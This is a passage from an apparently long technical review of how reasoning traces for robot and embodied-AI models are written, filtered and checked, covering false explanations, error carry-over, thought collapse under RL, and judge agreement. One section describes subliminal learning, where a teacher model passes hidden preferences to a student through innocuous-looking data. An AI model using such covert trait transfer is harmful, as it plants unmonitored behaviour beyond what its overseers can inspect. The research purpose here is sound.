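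A developer can block this route by having the student predict the action before it writes the explanation. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) tested a model that works in this order, and also found that reasoning text strongly influences the decision when it comes first. With the order reversed, a false explanation comes too late to affect the current action, but it can still affect the next one if the student keeps the text as memory.

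### What the student carries between steps

The student in *ERA* has a very short memory. At step t it receives the instruction, the current image and

h(t) = (z(t−1), a(t−1), e(t−1)),

which are its last trace, its last action and the simulator's feedback on that action. Anything older survives only if the latest trace repeats it. Chen and colleagues call this self-summarization, and it keeps the input short however long the task lasts. They tested several versions on unseen tasks before RL:

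| What the student receives about the past | Household | Arm control |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 3.1% |
| Last step, without its reflection | 40% | 29.2% |
| Last step, with its reflection | 47% | 32.3% |
| Last five steps, without reflections | 37% | 25.4% |
| Last five steps, with reflections | 46% | 29.1% |

The 7-point household gain from reflections is only about one standard error with 100 tasks. But reflections helped in all six comparisons, including two with a three-step memory, so the student probably uses them.

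One printed example shows how a false reflection might mislead the student. The instruction described the target as the object known for bending light into a colourful display, and a triangular prism was on the table. A student without RL chose a yellow cube, and its next reflection began, "The task is to pick up the yellow cube." The original instruction was still in the prompt, but the student had restated its mistake as the task. After RL, the student chose the prism.

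The student may have misread the same riddle twice, so repetition alone does not prove that the memory caused the second mistake. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports on reasoning errors. A stored claim spreads only if the model reuses it before something else corrects it. To test this, a researcher could replace "yellow cube" with "prism" in the stored trace and see whether the next action changes. Chen and colleagues removed all reflections, true and false, so their experiment shows that reflections help on average but not how much damage the false ones do.

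Even a low error rate affects many attempts. If each step has a 5% chance of adding a false claim, and steps are independent, the chance of at least one false claim in 20 steps is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If 5% of steps contain a false claim and the errors are independent, 64% of 20-step episodes and 40% of ten-step episodes contain at least one. The 5% is an assumption, since nobody has published a count for these traces. A false claim also doesn't always cause a failure. If errors cluster in a few confusing kitchens, fewer episodes contain any, but those episodes contain more.

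How long a false claim stays in memory matters as much as how often one appears. If a false claim has a 5% chance of appearing at each step and a chance r of disappearing, the share of steps with a false claim in memory approaches 0.05 / (0.05 + r) over a long episode. That share is about 9% if r is 50%, and 50% if r is 5%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work through the harsher case in which any error ruins the task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of finishing falls to one half after about

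H = ln 0.5 / ln p

steps. That is 14 steps at 95% accuracy and 69 at 99%. If household tasks worked like this, removing four errors in every hundred steps would make tasks five times as long feasible, which would justify a lot of checking. But robots can often recover from a mistake, so the formula overstates the benefit.

Errors can also lack independence because one makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary matching words to numbers and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The models had all the information they needed, but even the best, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then put wrong totals in the earlier turns. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models did not help.

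Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. It's unclear whether the student in *ERA* would, because it writes before it acts but learned to do so by imitating short traces. Its one-step memory does limit how many of its old mistakes it sees. What it has to remember also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could maintain a written counter that only went up by one, a much simpler task than looking up a number and adding it. But inserting blocks of other text into the context harmed the counter far more than the models' work on the current item. A student might similarly keep describing the current image correctly after losing track of which steps it has finished.

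Feedback corrects some of these errors. At step 5 of the plate task, the input contains both the false claim that the plate is on the counter and the simulator's message that the robot is holding it. A student that learns to rely on the message can drop the false claim immediately.

The simulator can only reject invalid actions, though. In another household task, the robot had to put two spray bottles in a cabinet. A student without RL put the first one away and then kept finding the same bottle. Under the prompt's rules, finding an object is always valid if the object is in the scene, so the simulator had no grounds to reject the action. After RL, the student asked for the second bottle by its own label. In arm control, the prompt lists every object's coordinates again at each step, so a wrong position need not last. But moving the gripper above the wrong object is still a valid action.

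The student also learns some error correction from the training data. Each annotated trace appears twice, first as text for the student to write and then as history in the input for the next step. At step 9 of the plate task, GPT-4o wrote that the spoon was on a tray. The history at step 10 includes that sentence, but the target trace doesn't mention a tray and describes the spoon as being on the table. This usefully teaches the student that it can override its history, but the new location is also wrong, because the robot is holding the spoon.

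### What survives reinforcement learning

RL starts from the fine-tuned student, so the student's habits carry over. In the household tasks, Chen and colleagues ran 15 rounds of 50 attempts, or about 750 in total. An error in a rare situation might come up only once or twice in that many attempts, and RL cannot correct a mistake the student never makes during them.

They also compared scores before and after RL for students that had started from different datasets. They found correlations of 0.88 to 0.97 and concluded that performance after fine-tuning reliably predicts the final result. Each correlation is based on only six datasets, and the one for unseen household tasks, 0.90, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.99. The datasets also aren't independent, because all six include the same recorded trajectories, with or without annotations.

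Even with a high correlation, rankings could reverse after RL. Before RL, the student trained on raw trajectories and the exercises about the environment scored 39% on unseen household tasks, and the student trained on annotated trajectories scored 37%. After RL, the first student scored 42% and the second scored 49%.

A correlation between success rates also can't show that particular errors persist. If RL removed the same share of mistakes from every student, the ranking would stay the same and the correlation would remain high. RL could also replace every old mistake with a new one without changing the ranking. Showing persistence would require counting a specific error, such as misplaced held objects, in the training data and in the student's traces before and after RL. The error analysis that Chen and colleagues published counts broad categories, so it can't show whether a specific error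 persists.

In mathematics, where researchers have trained far more models, scores before RL are often a weaker predictor of scores afterwards. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of language models with supervised fine-tuning and then RL. In one group, scores before RL explained only 43% of the variation in scores afterwards, whereas the correlations in *ERA* correspond to 77–94%. Training on the shortest solutions raised scores quickly at first but led to a significantly worse final model than training on randomly chosen ones. A robot developer who picks annotations by the student's score before RL could likewise end up with a worse final model.

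RL can also introduce bad reasoning that no annotator wrote. In *GTR*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter VLM to play a card game in which the player must combine four cards into a formula equal to 24, and rewarded only its actions. The model's written thoughts soon became nearly identical, whatever the cards. For example, it wrote that it should append a 10 to the formula in quite different situations, even when this was illegal. Wei and colleagues call this thought collapse, and neither a larger model nor longer training prevented it.

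To fix this, they had GPT-4o correct the model's thoughts at every step. The model learned to imitate the corrected thoughts while RL continued to train its actions. In the card game, RL alone left success at 2.5%, slightly below the starting model's 3.0%. Imitating corrected thoughts without RL raised it to 11.0%, and combining the two raised it to 17.5%. GPT-4o itself reached 13.5% with the same calculation tool. In simulated household tasks, peak success was 4% with RL alone and 17% with corrections.

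The corrections had to be good and had to continue during training. Without the calculation tool, GPT-4o's corrections no longer improved performance, and gradually reducing their weight could bring the collapse back. Results were also poor when the student imitated the corrector's actions as well as its thoughts. In some of those cases, GPT-4o had wrongly approved thoughts that did not match the actions. Correction during RL is thus another round of annotation, in which the annotator can introduce new errors.

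The student in *ERA* did improve under RL, although its rewards on household tasks were not based directly on its text. It started much stronger, with 47% success on unseen tasks, and it earned rewards for sub-goals, which may be why it avoided such a collapse. But Chen and colleagues had switched off the optional penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned version, so its text could drift. A false sentence after RL may therefore come from the annotations or from RL itself, and a reader can't tell which from the sentence alone.

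### From one dataset to the next

Developers often reuse data that someone else generated, including its mistakes. To test SpaceThinker, a synthetic set of questions and answers about distances in photographs, for arm control, Chen and colleagues trained on all 11,413 pairs. The example they print pairs a photograph of cars parked on a snowy street with a question about how far the cars are from the street. The question makes little sense because the cars are on the street. The answer nevertheless includes the claim that a distance "like 20.33 inches feels particularly plausible", before ending with the conclusion that there is essentially no distance.

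The odd precision suggests that a measuring program produced the number and a language model then had to justify it. If so, this is hindsight annotation and has the same weakness as GPT-4o's explanation of the lamp, except that here the answer was also meaningless.

Adding SpaceThinker still improved the results. With raw trajectories, success on unseen arm-control tasks rose from 7.3% to 18.8% before RL and from 21.9% to 27.1% after it. The first gain is more than two standard errors, but the second is less than one. With annotated trajectories, the final gain was only two points, from 35.5% to 37.5%.

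These results show that a dataset can help despite containing nonsense, but one printed example isn't enough to tell how much nonsense there was. The order of training may also have limited the damage. The student made one pass through SpaceThinker, then two passes through trajectories from the environment where it would be tested, so the later training could have overridden bad habits. Training on the same set without the faulty pairs would show whether they harmed the student's performance.

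In R&B-EnCoRe, the student writes the next dataset itself, so an error can persist without any new annotator. In the earlier pepper example, the false trace was three times as common as the true one. Another round should leave that ratio about the same if the student samples traces according to their learned probabilities. If it always writes its most likely trace, a single round removes the true one.

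Outside robotics, a model can also pass on traits that don't show in any individual sentence. In experiments on *subliminal learning*, researchers tell a teacher model to love cats, for example, and have it generate lists of numbers. They discard anything except numbers and train a student model on what remains. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal far more often than it did before training.

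*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that related traits spread too. A teacher that preferred emerald could make its student favour green even more strongly than emerald. In 75% of the evaluations, some other trait of the same kind gained more than the teacher's own. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or solutions to mathematics problems, which are closer to reasoning traces than lists of numbers are.

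Checking each trace against a simulator would not catch this kind of transfer, because every sentence could be true. However, the effect seems fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model instead of all its weights. Transfer was strongest with additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. In one case, wolves appeared in 50.4% of a student model's answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% when they removed it. The rate was 8.9% without any such training.

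Zhao and Zhong tested only teachers and students that started from the same model, so the effect probably doesn't matter much in *ERA*, where a Qwen model learned from text written by GPT-4o. R&B-EnCoRe is closer to their setup because both of its students start from the same base model. If the first student had an odd habit, such as favouring the left-hand drawer, the second might pick it up even from traces that never mention drawers.

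## Reflections on mistakes: invented, inserted or experienced

Written reflections are supposed to teach the student to notice its own mistakes and recover, which would make errors in the training data matter less. But developers mostly train on successful demonstrations. In *Think Twice, Act Once*, Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 attempts from an already trained policy for one household benchmark and discarded the failures, which made up less than 3%. An annotator that must write a reflection for every step of such data has almost no mistakes to report. It can write formulaic approval, as GPT-4o did when it called the plan for the plate and spoon "still valid", or it can invent a problem.

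A student trained on approving reflections will tend to generate them whatever it does, and it makes mistakes far more often than the demonstrator did. Even Chen and colleagues' best student failed more than half of the unseen household tasks before RL. Developers who want useful reflections therefore need examples of mistakes, and they have found several sources of them.

| Source of the mistake | Did the failure happen? | Does the student make this mistake? | Did anyone test the stated cause? |
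|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: a model writes a failed version of a successful attempt | No | Nobody measured it | No |
| Inserted: developers add a fault to a successful attempt | Only as a simulated fault | No, the fault is in the hardware | No need, since the developers chose the cause |
| Collected: developers find the first wrong action in a failed attempt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Experienced: software runs an alternative action and records the result | Yes | Usually | Partly, since the results of both actions are on record |

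### Invented mistakes and yes/no verdicts

Singhi and colleagues used invented mistakes to train a *verifier*, a model that checks proposed actions before the robot carries them out. They gave o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, about 4,500 successful trajectories from LangR, a set of simulated household tasks with unusual wordings, and about 6,500 from ALFRED. They prompted o3 to write a failed version of each one and to "just imagine some mistakes" that a robot might plausibly make, such as fetching the wrong object or skipping a necessary step. o3 also wrote a short argument and a yes/no verdict for every action in both versions. They then trained the verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect actions.

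In one example, the instruction is to fetch a tennis racket from between two beds and turn on the lamp. In o3's version, the robot mistakes the racket for a baseball bat, tries to pick up the bat and later switches the lamp off. According to the verdict on the attempted pick-up, there is no bat, so the simulator "would return failure". This is a prediction, because Singhi and colleagues don't describe running the invented failures in a simulator. Without a run, there is also no image of what the robot would have seen after a mistake.

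Under the prompt's rules, the verdict depends only on the action, so an action that advances the task is correct even if the robot chose it for a wrong reason. In another invented failure, the robot goes to the kitchen counter for a bowl, although the instruction asks for a cleanser. Going to the counter gets a "yes" because the cleanser might be there too, but picking up the bowl gets a "no". Training on such verdicts teaches a model to recognise useful actions, but also to accept false reasons.

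At each step, the policy proposes 16 actions with reasons, and the verifier judges each one five times. Counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the score of action n is

σ(n) = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ + v₅) / 5,

and the robot carries out the action with the highest score. This takes 96 model calls per step instead of one, but many of them run in parallel, so the time per step rises only from three seconds to eight.

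| | LangR | ALFRED tasks from *EmbodiedBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 65% | 44% |
| With an untrained verifier | 64% | 44% |
| With the trained verifier | 71% | 49% |

LangR has 800 test instructions and the other benchmark has 300, so the gain on LangR is about two and a half standard errors and the gain on the other is only a little over one. The same three-billion-parameter verifier also raised the success rate of a 72-billion-parameter policy from 30% to 38%, although the verifier had not trained on that policy's actions.

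The untrained verifier's results show that proposing more actions isn't enough, but not that the mistakes o3 invented were realistic. Nobody counted how often the policy makes them. The verdicts could help even if it never does, because the verifier also learns from them how the environment works, for instance that the robot must find an object before picking it up.

A verifier trained without images did as well as the version with images on LangR and almost as well on the other benchmark (47.5%). It could still read the policy's own description of the scene. From that description, it could tell that a sponge is not a sports object, but not that a plate described as "on the counter" is really in the robot's hand. The version with images may be better at catching such wrong descriptions, although these scores barely show it. In one printed test case, it rejected an attempt to put down a bowl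 that the robot had failed to pick up.

The experiment is good evidence that invented mistakes can help a second model veto bad actions. It did not test whether a student can learn to correct itself, because the policy never trained on the failures.

### Inserted faults and collected failures

The acting model does train on mistakes in the work of Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied-Reasoner*. Their student, a seven-billion-parameter VLM, searches simulated rooms for hidden objects and then moves or uses them. It trained in three stages, with these success rates on 809 tasks in new rooms:

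| Stage | Training data | Trajectories | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 14.8% |
| Imitation | Action sequences derived from simulator data, with thoughts by GPT-4o | 1,128 | 25.5% |
| Self-exploration | The student's own successful attempts | 6,246 | 65.4% |
| Self-correction | Attempts that contain a mistake and a reflection on it | 2,016 | 81.0% |

OpenAI's o1, which had no such training, reached 71.7%.

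The researchers made some of the self-correction data by inserting a fault into successful attempts. The robot sets off for the refrigerator but ends up at a table, or its arm fails to respond once. After a reflection, the robot repeats the same action and it works. The rest of the data came from the student's failed attempts. The researchers compared each one with a sequence of actions known to solve the task, added a reflection at the first wrong action and continued with a correct solution. The wrong actions stay in the student's input, but the student is not trained to reproduce them, so it can learn to respond to a mistake without learning to make it.

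The developers know the cause of an inserted fault for certain. But the remedy for every inserted fault is to try again. In the plate example, trying again would fail every time because the robot's hand would still be full. A student that trains on many temporary faults may learn to repeat any action that fails.

The student's own failures call for more varied corrections, but their causes are less certain. In a search task, the first departure from the known solution may be a harmless detour, and the mistake that caused the failure may come later. To find out, someone would have to rerun the attempt with only the first departure changed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues do not report such a test.

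The last stage helped most on composite tasks, which involve moving several objects in order. Success rose from 26.7% to 54.3% on these tasks and from 60.0% to 65.2% on simple searches. The reflections may explain the larger gain, since long tasks offer more chances to go wrong, but this stage also gave the student 2,016 more trajectories with correct endings, which were longer on average than the earlier ones. No student was trained on the same trajectories without the reflections, and there is no separate score for recovering from a fault.

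A further test used 30 tasks in real rooms. A person held the camera and carried out the model's commands, so there was no robot arm to fail. By the published percentages, the student completed 17 tasks and o1 completed 15.

### Mistakes that really happened

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, had software carry out the wrong action and record what followed. At each step s of a demonstration, the student's model proposes alternatives to the expert's action a. If the expert's action leads to state s⁺ and an alternative b leads to state s⁻, the same model then writes a reflection

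c ~ q(c | s, a, s⁺, b, s⁻)

on why the expert's action was better. Training lowers −log π(c, a | s), so the student learns to write the comparison and then choose the expert's action. The student's model is its own annotator here, which at least means that most of the alternatives are actions it might really take. In the household tasks, a random valid action replaced any proposal that was impossible.

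All eight test environments were text or software, including a text-only version of household tasks, a simulated web shop and a travel planner. Reflections improved on plain imitation for all three models in all eight environments, by between 0.6 and 15 points. For the largest of the three, with eight billion parameters, the researchers also tried other ways of adding to the expert's actions:

| Training | Household tasks in text | Web shop |
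|---|---|---|
| Expert actions only | 80.5% | 47.3% |
| With reasons written without running any alternative | 74.2% | 25.0% |
| With reflections on alternatives that software had run | 85.2% | 58.2% |
| With practice at predicting the results of actions, and no reflections | 85.9% | 58.6% |

The middle rows are the closest any of these works comes to testing whether a reflection needs to be based on a real outcome. The household percentages are consistent with a test of 128 tasks, which would make the 11-point gap 14 tasks, or a little over two standard errors. The web shop gap is far too large to be due to chance.

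Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute the damage to made-up facts in the ungrounded reasons. That may be right, but the two students' data also differed in other ways. The ungrounded reasons did not compare the expert's action with any alternative. The reflections were also mixed with plain expert data, and the researchers describe no such mixture for the ungrounded reasons.

The student in the last row practised predicting what would follow each action, then trained on the expert's actions, and did as well as the student with reflections. This suggests that much of the benefit could come from learning about consequences in any form, not specifically from the written lesson. Reflections did have an advantage in some tasks that depend on long plans. The eight-billion-parameter model scored 32.2% in travel planning with reflections and 25.0% with prediction. In simulated science experiments,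 it scored 68.0% with reflections and 57.0% with prediction.

A reflection based on a real outcome can also give an unsound reason. In one printed example, a customer wants blue wireless headphones, and the expert picks a blue pair without decorative ears. In its reflection, the model rejects a blue pair with ears as possibly the wrong style, though the customer stated no style preference. The model had to explain why the expert's choice was better, even where another choice might have been just as good. The researchers found that two to four alternatives per step worked best, partly because larger sets sometimes included other actions that led to success.

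Other reflections contain true information that the student could not have had. One task is to move a log file into a new folder called "archive". One of the alternatives, a command that lists files, revealed that the folder already existed, and the reflection includes this as a reason not to create it. But at that point in the recorded attempt, nobody has listed the files. In a customer-service example, the reflection's reason for doing a lookup relies on the user ID that the lookup returned. As with the knife in the third drawer, the student learns to assert things it has no way of knowing.

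### Learning from reflections on the job

The methods so far finish training before the student starts work. In *Reflective Test-Time Planning*, the method that Hong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Trials and Errors*, propose, training continues during the task itself. It uses three copies of one model:

1. The first copy proposes several actions.
2. The second writes a reflection on each proposal and scores it from 0 to 100, and the robot carries out the best one.
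3. The third writes a reflection and a score based on what happened.
4. When the robot leaves a room, or after five steps, the third copy scores the earlier actions again with hindsight. Putting a small object on a shelf may look like a success until it turns out to block the only space for a large one.
5. The hindsight score s becomes a reward r = 2s/100 − 1, and training lowers −r · log π(a | x) for the first copy. The second copy trains to write the hindsight reflection in advance, and the third stays fixed.

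The initial training data again contained invented mistakes, because GPT-5 wrote whole trajectories with failures, results and reflections. But Hong and colleagues ran these trajectories in a physics simulator and rejected those whose written results did not match the simulator's. Before this filter, GPT-5's annotations agreed with the simulator 85% of the time, even though its prompt included the layout of the rooms and the dimensions of the objects. The verifier experiment used different tasks and a different model, so o3's error rate could be higher or lower. Still, a 15% disagreement rate is a reason to run invented failures before training on them.

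The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time and measured average success on four kinds of simulated household task.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 33.7% |
| No scoring before the action | 11.5% |
| No learning after the action | 12.5% |
| Neither | 10.4% |
| No training of the copy that proposes actions | 22.2% |
| No training of the copy that scores them in advance | 12.2% |
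| Learning from immediate reflections instead of hindsight | 15.6% |

On average, scoring before an action and learning after it helped little separately but a lot together. The exception was packing objects into tight spaces, where learning alone raised success from 0% to 33.5%. On the other three kinds of task, learning alone did worse than using neither part. Giving the version with neither part three times as many steps did not help it, so extra time does not explain the gain.

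Tripling the initial data written by GPT-5 raised the success rate of the version with neither part from 10.4% to 15.9%, but lowered the full method's to 20.7%. Hong and colleagues think the larger dataset tied the student model too closely to GPT-5's way of reasoning and made later training unstable. They also think that GPT-5's reflections mainly taught the student what a reflection looks like, and that the student learned from its own results how to recover.

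This is the only one of the four works that includes a test on a real robot. A Franka arm had to fit objects into a cupboard with several compartments, and it received a success or failure signal after each action. Without further training on real-world data, the full method got 40.6% of the objects into some compartment, compared with 13.1% without scoring and learning. It put only 13.4% in the right compartment, compared with 4.5% without scoring and learning.

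The ablations show that the reflection process works, but not that the explanations are correct. The copy of the model that proposes actions trains only on the score, so a wrong explanation with the right score has the same effect on its training as a correct one. The text of an explanation affects the system only when it enters that copy's next prompt or helps train the copy that scores actions in advance. No version trained the scoring copy on scores without explanations.

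People rated the reflections at 95% for causal quality in familiar environments, but a rating mostly measures whether a cause sounds right. If a reflection attributes a failed placement to a box in the way, researchers could test that by removing the box and trying again. In another comparison, people wrote the reflections in place of the third copy, which raised success in scans of real homes from 19.5% to 21.9%, or one more task out of 41. The model's reflections were evidently good enough for this method, but nobody tested false reflections, which might also have been good enough.

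### Isolating the value of a true reflection

To measure the effect of the reflection alone, developers could collect a student's own failed actions in a simulator and pair each with a correction that works. Four copies of the student would then train on the same actions and images. One would receive no reflection, one a reflection from an unrelated failure, one a plausible but false cause, and one a cause that developers had confirmed by rerunning the attempt with only that cause changed. The reflections should all be about the same length and use only information available to the student at that point in the task.

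The test should count recoveries as well as completed tasks, because a student can raise its success rate by making fewer mistakes without getting better at correcting them. It should include some failures where trying again is right and some where it is useless. It would also have to be larger than most of the tests above. With success rates near 50%, each student needs about 800 attempts for a five-point difference between them to reach two standard errors.

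## What quality checks catch and what they miss

Confirming a stated cause by rerunning the failure takes a simulator and a lot of time, so developers tend to use simpler checks. They compare each trace with a record of the scene, a required format, a known answer, or the opinion of a second model or a person. These checks can expose an error only if it conflicts with what the trace is compared against. They often catch false statements about objects and movements but often miss false reasons, especially when the action being explained was right.

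### Records of the world

In the household simulator, a program can look up what the robot is holding, so it could have flagged the traces in which GPT-4o said a held plate or spoon was on a nearby surface. The program would first have to work out which object and place each sentence refers to, which is difficult with free text. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in arm control by using fixed wording for scene descriptions. They then had a program grade the student's own descriptions during RL.

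The program picks out the colour and type of each object in the description and compares them with the simulator's list, which runs from left to right. If m of the N objects match in the same position, the score is

q = m / N.

The student gains 0.5 in reward if q is above 0.75 and loses 0.5 if q is below 0.25 or the program can't read the description.

With five objects on the table, four correct entries give q = 0.8 and earn the same reward as five, so the reward doesn't train the student to fix the remaining error. The program also ignores coordinates, which matter more to the arm than colours do, and it gives too much weight to order. A student that leaves out the rightmost of five different objects still scores 0.8. If it leaves out the leftmost, every later entry moves up one place, nothing matches, and it loses reward. Inventing a sixth object at the right-hand end doesn't lower the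 score, because the program stops comparing after the fifth.

Tightening these rules would be easy, but it might not help the robot. When rewarded only for task success, the student completed 41.7% of unseen arm-control tasks, and adding the description reward didn't change that. When the student already earned rewards for sub-goals, adding the description reward raised success from 42.8% to 43.8%, a gain of about one task.

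The student had learned from accurate descriptions before RL, so it may have had few errors left to correct. Or its descriptions may have improved without affecting its movements. Success rates can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the check on the text does little to explain why RL improved arm control, which weakens the case for relying on RL to correct the traces.

Most measurements from a real robot are of the robot itself. Developers can compute movement labels from its recorded positions, but they usually have no position records for objects such as a plate or a cup.

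### Structure

The robot's own measurements can still show when one part of a task ends and the next begins. *EMMA-X* (Sun, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the 2024 embodied chain-of-thought data in which the robot is labelled as still moving towards a pot cover when it is already closing its gripper around the cover. Gemini had written that label from text alone. Labelling each frame separately also gave noisy results, probably because a single frame provides too little context.

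Sun and colleagues therefore divided each of 60,000 recordings into segments before Gemini wrote anything. For two moments i and j, they added up the differences in the gripper's position p, its orientation r and the time t:

d(i, j) = ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ + ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖ + 0.03 · |tᵢ − tⱼ|.

An algorithm groups moments that are close by this measure. A new segment starts when the group changes or the gripper opens or closes. Gemini then receives the images one segment at a time and writes one sub-task and one reason per segment.

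With this method, a label such as "moving to the pot cover" should no longer continue after the gripper closes. But the label will end at the same point even if the gripper closes on the wrong pot cover or on nothing.

On twelve real-robot tasks, the student trained on these labels succeeded in 57.5% of attempts, compared with 33.3% for OpenVLA and 15.0% for the 2024 policy. The student also learned to predict where the gripper would be at the start of the next segment, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better labels. The 2024 policy had beaten OpenVLA in its developers' own tests, which suggests the results depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

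Developers can also replace prose with a format that a program can check. In *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision*, Adami, Tubaldo and colleagues (2026) had a large model write *behaviour trees* for simulated scenes and trained a 12-billion-parameter VLM on 10,000 examples. A behaviour tree is a branching plan that combines actions with tests. One kind of branch runs its steps in order and stops if any fails, while another tries an alternative after a failure. Before the robot moves, a program can confirm that the tree follows the format's grammar and contains the required safeguards, such as testing the gripper's position before closing it.

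Adami and colleagues call a tree structurally sound if it follows the grammar, and behaviourally grounded if its positions fit the scene. A structurally sound tree can still send the robot to the right-hand gear when the instruction asked for the left-hand one. Separate perception software supplies the positions, and if it gets them wrong, the tree is still valid.

Trees have one advantage over prose. A written trace may falsely claim that the robot has picked up the gear, and the student will learn to write the same thing. A tree can include a test of whether the gripper is holding an object, so the robot checks the claim each time it runs the plan. But trees avoid false reasons only because they have no place for the reason behind an action.

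### Known answers

When a question has a known answer, developers can discard traces that reach a different one. Acuna, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Long Grounded Thoughts*, relied on this idea when they built a set of more than a million questions about images. Part of the set pairs a better response with a worse one. For these pairs, they counted a rationale as correct if its answer was correct, without checking the rationale itself, and called this a reasonable approximation at scale.

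How well an answer check filters out faulty rationales depends partly on how easy the answer is to guess. Suppose 80% of rationales are sound and always lead to the right answer, while the other 20% are faulty and end in a random guess. With four options, a quarter of the faulty rationales pass the check and make up about 6% of those kept. With two options, half of them pass and make up about 11%.

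In one printed response, a model that had already trained on this data answers a question about which side of a dog a wristband is on. The model first writes that the image contains no dog. It then notes that the question mentions one, looks again, finds a small dog on a paddleboard and picks the right option. A check on the answer would accept the whole text, including the false statement at the start. It would also accept a response in which the model never found the dog and guessed the right option.

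Acuna and colleagues extended the rationales with a language model that worked from written descriptions and could not see the images. The model often referred to "the image description", so the researchers blocked such phrases with pattern-matching rules. The finished text reads as though the model had seen the image, but it can still contain errors from the written description.

Training on this data nevertheless improved a seven-billion-parameter VLM on several visual tests and on questions about a robot's surroundings, even though the data included no robot images. In a test with 750,000 examples, the student did worse when trained on short rationales from a VLM than when trained on answers alone, but better when trained on the extended rationales. Acuna and colleagues suspect that the short rationales contained too much poor reasoning.

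An answer check is less useful for robot annotation than for these image questions, because the annotator already has the recorded action and nearly every trace will agree with it. Agreement is also weak evidence that the trace gives the right reason. Suppose a car stops behind a stationary lorry while the traffic light ahead is red. "I am stopping because the lorry has stopped" and "I am stopping because the light is red" both agree with the recorded action. The two reasons lead to different actions only when the light turns green and the lorry stays put. A student that learned the second reason might then drive into the lorry. To tell the two reasons apart, a developer would need a recording of such a moment or a simulator that can create one.

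Under NVIDIA's rules, printed in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), annotators should prefer the immediate cause, such as a stopped vehicle, to a background condition, such as a red light further ahead. During RL, a program also checks whether the driving model's words match its actions. It turns the planned path into simple movements, such as gentle braking or steering left, and compares them with the behaviour described in the trace. The model gets a reward of 1 if both speed and steering agree, and 0 if either disagrees or the program can't interpret the text.

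This program would still accept both explanations for stopping behind the lorry, because they describe the same movement.

### Other models as judges

A model can check a trace's reasoning as well as its answer. In *DRT*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 write several traces for each reasoning problem and then judge them. A trace could pass only if it reached the right answer, every observation rested on something visible in the image, and every step followed from an observation, the problem statement or an established rule. A trace that estimated a length by eye and then treated it as given should fail, even if its answer was right. The final set covered 8,936 problems with images and 5,788 without.

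This test is stricter than checking for agreement with the answer, and it could catch some false reasons for right actions. But GPT-5.1 may misread an image in the same way when it writes a trace and when it judges one.

The effect of shared mistakes is easy to calculate. Let b be the share of bad traces before the check, c the share of bad traces that the judge rejects, and f the share of good traces that it rejects by mistake. The share of bad traces afterwards is

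b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

Suppose 10% of traces are bad and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. If it catches 80% of the bad traces, 2.3% of the traces it accepts are bad (0.02 / (0.02 + 0.855)). If it misses the same kinds of errors as the annotator and catches only 30%, that share rises to 7.6% (0.07 / (0.07 + 0.855)). The weaker judge also rejects more good traces than bad ones, 4.5% of the original set against 3%. Running it a second time would help little, because it would tend to miss the same errors.

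Developers rarely publish c and f. They more commonly report how often a judge agrees with people, and *Alpamayo-R1* has one of the better measurements. GPT-5 wrote most of the explanations in NVIDIA's driving data and also graded a set of 2,000 samples. To limit invented judgements, the researchers split the grading into true-or-false questions about the driving decision, the causes and the link between them. GPT-5's grades matched people's grades 92% of the time. Because people graded the same explanations, errors that GPT-5 made when writing them and then missed when grading should show up as disagreements.

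A figure of 92% sounds better than it may be. The expected agreement is

(1 − b)(1 − f) + bc.

If 10% of the explanations are bad, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 90% of the time. Agreement of 92% could therefore mean that the judge catches anywhere from 20% of the bad explanations to all of them, depending on how many good ones it rejects. The two judges in the previous calculation would have agreement of 93.5% and 88.5%, only five points apart, even though one leaves more than three times as many bad traces as the other. The 10% is again an assumption, and the same agreement would be more impressive if a larger share of the explanations were bad.

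A developer could measure c directly by taking traces that a simulator has confirmed, changing "in the hand" to "on the counter" in some of them, and counting how many of the altered traces the judge rejects. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the result would probably be an upper limit on c.

It also helps if a judge declines to answer when it can't tell. The verifier that Xu and colleagues used had to return a pass or a fail. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of whether models recognise gaps in their knowledge, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model. Of the questions the model didn't answer correctly, this is the share on which it guessed instead of declining.

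A model can have a high rate and still give few wrong answers. For example, one that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest gives a wrong answer to 5% of all questions.

The questions test factual recall, so the results don't show how often a model would misstate where a plate is in a photograph. But a developer could test a judge in a similar way, by giving it claims that can't be checked from the image and counting how often it passes or fails them instead of declining to rule.

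### People

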